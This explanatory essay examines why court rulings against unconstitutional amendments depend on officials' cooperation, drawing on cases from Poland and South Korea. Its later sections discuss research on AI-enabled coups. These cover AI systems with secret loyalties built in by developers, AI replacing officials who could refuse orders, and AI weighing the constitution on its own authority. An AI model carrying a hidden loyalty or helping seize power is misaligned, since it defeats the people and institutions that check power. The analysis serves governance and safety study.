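Courts have rarely stopped presidents from staying past their term limits, partly because a court commands no troops and controls no budget. A ruling that annuls an amendment changes what the government does only if other people act on it. Colombia's President Uribe accepted the ruling against his third term, while Niger's president dissolved the court that ruled against him.

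The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that all law depends on acceptance of this kind. An ordinary rule is valid if lawmakers followed the higher rules for making it, but the highest rules have no further rules to make them valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* explains that, on Hart's view, these are law only because officials embrace them as worth following. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart compares officials who apply the law to the scorer in a game, whose decisions have special authority because other rules confer it. An unamendable clause also depends on officials' acceptance. Roznai's trustee theory gives them a reason to rank the clause above a later amendment, but it cannot make them do so.

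If a court annuls the imaginary amendment on decrees and judges and the president keeps issuing decrees anyway, enforcing the ruling requires the cooperation of at least five groups.

| Officials | What the ruling requires of them |
|---|---|
| Official gazette | Publish the ruling and stop publishing the decrees as law |
| Lower courts and prosecutors | Refuse to apply the decrees |
| Election authority | Run the next election under the old law |
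| Treasury | Keep paying the lawful judges, and refuse to pay the president's replacements |
| Police and soldiers | Refuse to remove judges or close the legislature |

To carry out a ruling that strikes down an amendment, officials mostly have to carry on as before, which is easier than doing something new. But the president needs the same officials and can punish them sooner than the court can.

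### Why officials need to refuse together

An official who refuses an order alone will probably lose the job and change nothing. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats policing a government as a coordination problem. People can stop a ruler who breaks the rules if enough of them act together, but they may disagree about what counts as a breach, and the ruler can share the gains with one group to keep it from joining the others.

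Suppose 100 officials receive an order based on the annulled amendment, and the order fails if at least 40 of them refuse. Obeying is worth 0 to an official. Refusing is worth 2 if the order fails, because the official has a clear conscience and no fear of later prosecution, and −8 if it succeeds, because the president dismisses or jails those who refused. If *p* is the official's estimate of the chance that enough others will refuse, refusing is the better choice when

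2p − 8(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8.

| Situation | Estimate of *p* | Value of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruling, and officials disagree about which abuses go too far | 50% | −3 | All obey |
| A divided court relies on an unwritten principle | 70% | −1 | All obey |
| A court enforces an express clause that everyone knows | 90% | +1 | All refuse |

The officials dislike the order equally in all three situations, and only their expectations of one another differ. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution must give citizens focal points, or clear lines that help them act together when officials overstep. The numbers here are invented, but they suggest that express clauses have an advantage unrelated to their legal rank, because fewer people can claim not to have seen the line. A judge-made doctrine may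 gain the same advantage after fifty years, as India's perhaps has.

Jacobi and colleagues argue that a constitution must also keep the stakes of politics low, so that losing an election is bearable. *Resisting democratic backsliding* (Choudhry 2018) applies this idea to Germany. Drawing on reports that three German émigrés wrote for American intelligence in the 1940s, Choudhry attributes stability to parties that have more to gain by competing under the constitution than by bringing it down. The usual explanation credits the Basic Law's success to human dignity, judicial enforcement and the eternity clause. But one of the émigrés, Otto Kirchheimer, accused Weimar judges of favouring the nationalist opposition over the left, so a clause enforced by those judges might have done little. Choudhry's account fits the fact that the German court has never had to annul an amendment. It doesn't rule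 out the usual explanation, though, since a clear prohibition may help sustain the parties' expectations.

Leaders can change officials' incentives to refuse orders without any new technology. In Gultasli's interview *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq discusses two American rulings. One gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution in 2024, and Huq thinks that in practice it will shield many subordinates too. The other, *Trump v. Slaughter*, lets the president dismiss almost any executive official. In the example, if immunity removed the fear of prosecution and this cut the reward for refusing from 2 to 1, officials would need to be 89% sure that their colleagues would also refuse, instead of 80%.

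### Poland's unpublished rulings

Polish governments have shown that control of the official gazette can be enough to block a constitutional court. Under a 2000 statute, the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings took effect when the prime minister published them there.

In December 2015 the new PiS majority passed a law requiring the Tribunal to sit with 13 judges and decide by a two-thirds majority. The Tribunal struck the law down on 9 March 2016. According to *A New Step in the Polish Constitutional Crisis* (Boy 2025), the government refused to publish the judgment, claiming it was invalid because the judges had not followed the law they were striking down. Two days after the ruling, the Venice Commission adopted its *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016). The opinion called a refusal to publish contrary to the rule of law, according to a summary by the Helsinki Foundation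 for Human Rights, but the government still refused.

After PiS lost power, Donald Tusk's government also refused to publish rulings by the Tribunal, which was full of PiS appointees. It argued that the court was unlawfully composed and that publishing its rulings would prolong the crisis. By November 2026 it had left 85 rulings unpublished, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

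Some of these unpublished rulings had little to do with party politics. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights reported that one judgment of June 2024 could raise the pensions of 150,000 to 200,000 people, but the social insurance office was waiting for it to be published before paying. Another concerned the law under which a court had banned a man from driving for life. A judge in Zamość asked the Tribunal whether an unpublished ruling had legal force, and in September 2025 it held by three votes to two that its rulings bind everyone once announced. The government did not accept that judgment either. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court rules against government's practice of not publishing its rulings* (2025) quotes a legal expert's complaint that lower courts differ on whether to follow unpublished rulings, so citizens' rights depend on which court hears their case.

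By late 2026, Polish officials could not agree on who belonged to the Constitutional Tribunal. Parliament had elected eight new judges, but President Karol Nawrocki had refused to swear in five of them. On 30 October all eight entered the building under state escort and suspended the chief justice, Bogdan Święczkowski. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) describes the argument over whether their meeting was valid. The meeting required two-thirds of the judges. Eight was too few out of 15, but the new judges excluded three opponents from the count, which left 12 and made eight exactly enough.

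On 18 November Poland's Supreme Court sided with the president, holding that only judges who had taken the oath before him could issue valid rulings, and that rulings take effect without publication. The justice minister called this resolution invalid too, because of how the judges who issued it had been appointed. A week later the government-backed judges extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months, and he rejected the decision as the work of "robed usurpers" (Notes from Poland, *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice*, 2026).

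Hart described a milder case of this kind in South Africa in the 1950s, when Parliament and the courts disagreed about Parliament's powers. Officials there still agreed on most other law, as Polish officials do.

Tusk's government had better reasons than the PiS government, because it could point to European judgments against the Tribunal's composition, whereas the PiS government was disabling a court that still worked. But officials can ignore an honest court by the same means as a captured one. Constitution drafters could at least stop governments from blocking rulings by not publishing them, either by letting a court publish its own rulings or by making them effective on announcement, though this would not have settled who the judges were.

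### Martial law in South Korea

South Korea came close to a constitutional rupture on 3 December 2024, and officials' reluctance helped to prevent it. Late that evening, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members, at least 151, demand it.

Legislators hurried to the building, some of them climbing the fence. Thousands of citizens gathered outside. Some blocked armed soldiers at the entrances, according to Asia Sentinel's *Top South Korean Court Upholds President's Impeachment*. Won (2025) reports in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that Yoon had ordered the troops to drag legislators out. Soldiers broke into the building but did not force their way into the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration,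 190 legislators voted to end martial law and none voted against. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon, which suspended him from office. The motion received 204 votes, four more than the required two-thirds. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to decide the case, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. All eight judges voted on 4 April 2025 to remove him. International IDEA's *Constitutional Court upholds President Yoon's impeachment* (2025) notes that conservative judges joined the ruling, which took effect immediately and required a new election within 60 days.

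*Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025) credits the constitutional system, but the order of events suggests that the system needed help. The court ruled four months after the danger had passed, and it could remove Yoon only because the Assembly had survived to impeach him. The judges said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

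Few soldiers openly mutinied. They moved slowly and avoided violence, which was enough to stop Yoon's plan because it required them to do something difficult quickly. The rule on ending martial law also helped, since a vote of 190 to 0 gave a very clear signal to anyone unsure what their colleagues would do. The case involved no amendment or unamendable clause, so it is evidence about official obedience and clear rules, but not direct evidence about limits on amendment.

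### Replacing the people who might refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, delay carrying them out or leak information. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal to that leader alone would no longer need their consent. They also warn that developers could build systems with a secret loyalty that surfaces only during a coup, and that a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

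Exclusive access to advanced AI would matter even to a leader who never used force. The report warns that the leader could have AI search constitutional safeguards for legal weaknesses. The search might find gaps like those in Israel's 80-vote rule, Germany's statute on electing constitutional judges and El Salvador's old amendment procedure. Human lawyers can find such gaps too, but AI could examine thousands of combinations of statutes, vacancies and deadlines. The opposition could also use AI to find and close the gaps if it had equally good systems and enough votes.

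In the example with 100 officials, the order fails only if at least 40 refuse. If a president replaces 61 of them with obedient AI systems, only 39 people who could refuse are left, so *p* falls to zero and every remaining official does better to obey, however clear the court's ruling is.

In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson thinks 10% of a force could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. He also recalls a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society would not cooperate with it, and suggests that automation could one day weaken that kind of pressure as well.

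If Yoon had commanded automated systems built to obey him instead of hesitant soldiers, the machines could have sealed the Assembly building within minutes or removed the legislators already inside. Neither a shouting crowd nor the risk of a later trial would have slowed them. The resolution to end martial law needed 151 votes and got 190, so keeping out 40 of the legislators who voted for it would have blocked it. Without the vote, Yoon would have had no legal duty to end martial law. If the machines had kept the Assembly closed, it could not have impeached him, and the Constitutional Court would have had no impeachment case to decide.

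Yoon might still have failed. The cabinet, the police, broadcasters and the rest of the army were human, and even after emptying the Assembly he would have had to govern a country that opposed him. But he would have had days, instead of six hours, to persuade or pressure those people.

### How far the argument reaches

No country has replaced its army or civil service with AI. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that their coup scenarios required AI much more capable than the systems that existed. They also wrote that military AI at the time followed instructions, and that its human operators were responsible for its legality. They rely on reasoning and invented scenarios, and have no actual case of such a coup to test them against.

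However, desk work will probably be easier to automate than soldiering. Publishing a gazette, paying salaries and maintaining an electoral roll need no robots, and Poland's governments blocked rulings just by not publishing them in the gazette. Automation could therefore weaken officials' cooperation with rulings long before a president could do without soldiers. This is an inference from the Polish case, in which people rather than AI decided not to publish.

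People would also be needed for some time to maintain the machines, run the data centres and supply updates, and they could refuse as soldiers can. Twenty engineers who know one another could coordinate more easily than an army, and each refusal would count for more, but a president could also vet, bribe or threaten them more easily. The companies that own the systems could cut off a government that misused them, but Forethought's paper describes company executives as a danger too, because they are best placed to build a secret loyalty into the systems.

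The most hopeful objection is that developers could build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Such a system would have no pension to lose or family to protect. It also wouldn't face the coordination problem in the same way, because its copies should mostly respond alike to the same order. If 61 of the 100 officials were systems that reliably refused, the order would fail even if every human obeyed. But this uniformity also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a deceptive argument that works on one copy may work on all of them. This risk supports Forethought's recommendation that armies buy AI from several independent providers.

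### Whose reading of the constitution the system would follow

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would write these requirements into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments, which a government cannot rewrite alone. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues would add a divided chain of command, so that an order needs approval from several officials and possibly faces a judicial veto. They would also bar government AI from serving a political party's interests.

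They acknowledge that it is unclear what such a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Such disagreement is usual when a court annuls an amendment and the executive rejects the ruling. Three simple rules give different results in the cases above.

| Rule for the AI system | South Korea, December 2024 | El Salvador, May 2021 | Poland, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the head of the executive | Helps to close the Assembly | Helps to install the new judges | No clear answer: president and prime minister disagree |
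| Obey the constitutional court | No answer: the court ruled four months later | Must decide whether the dismissed judges are still the court | Must decide which judges are the court |
| Do nothing while authorities disagree | Leaves the legislators alone | Does not help, but human police can still escort the new judges | Enforces neither side's rulings |

AI systems that obeyed the executive would defeat the purpose of an unamendable clause. In a country with an independent court, the natural choice is for them to obey the court. This would make the clause far stronger than it is now, because the systems would apply a ruling without first predicting what others would do. It would also make the court more valuable to capture. In El Salvador, a system that accepted the new judges would have enforced their ruling on re-election.

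An AI system could instead interpret the constitution itself, and might then recognise that a ban on amending the alternation rules still applied even after captured judges had reinterpreted those rules. But nobody elected or appointed it to do so. Critics of unamendability already object to judges whom no elected body can overrule, and they would have more reason to object to software. Leaders could also use AI to craft justifications that persuade military systems to help them, as Forethought warns.

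AI systems can stop a leader by doing nothing if the leader needs them to act, as Yoon needed his soldiers to act. This fails against a leader who has enough other force, for the reason Davidson gives about the passive 90%. Inaction could also do harm in ordinary administration, as it did to Polish pensioners when an office waited for politicians to settle a dispute about a court.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Developers could forbid systems from using force against legislators, judges or election officials who are carrying out their duties, whoever gives the order. Otherwise, the systems would continue to follow the last law that both sides accepted. A system could apply this rule in minutes, without waiting for a court, and it would have protected the Korean Assembly. It would also cover the most dangerous steps after a ruling against the imaginary amendment, since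 the president could not use the systems to remove the judges. This proposal is an inference from the cases, and it has limits. In Poland on 30 October 2026, a system guarding the Tribunal's door would have had to decide which of the people outside were judges.
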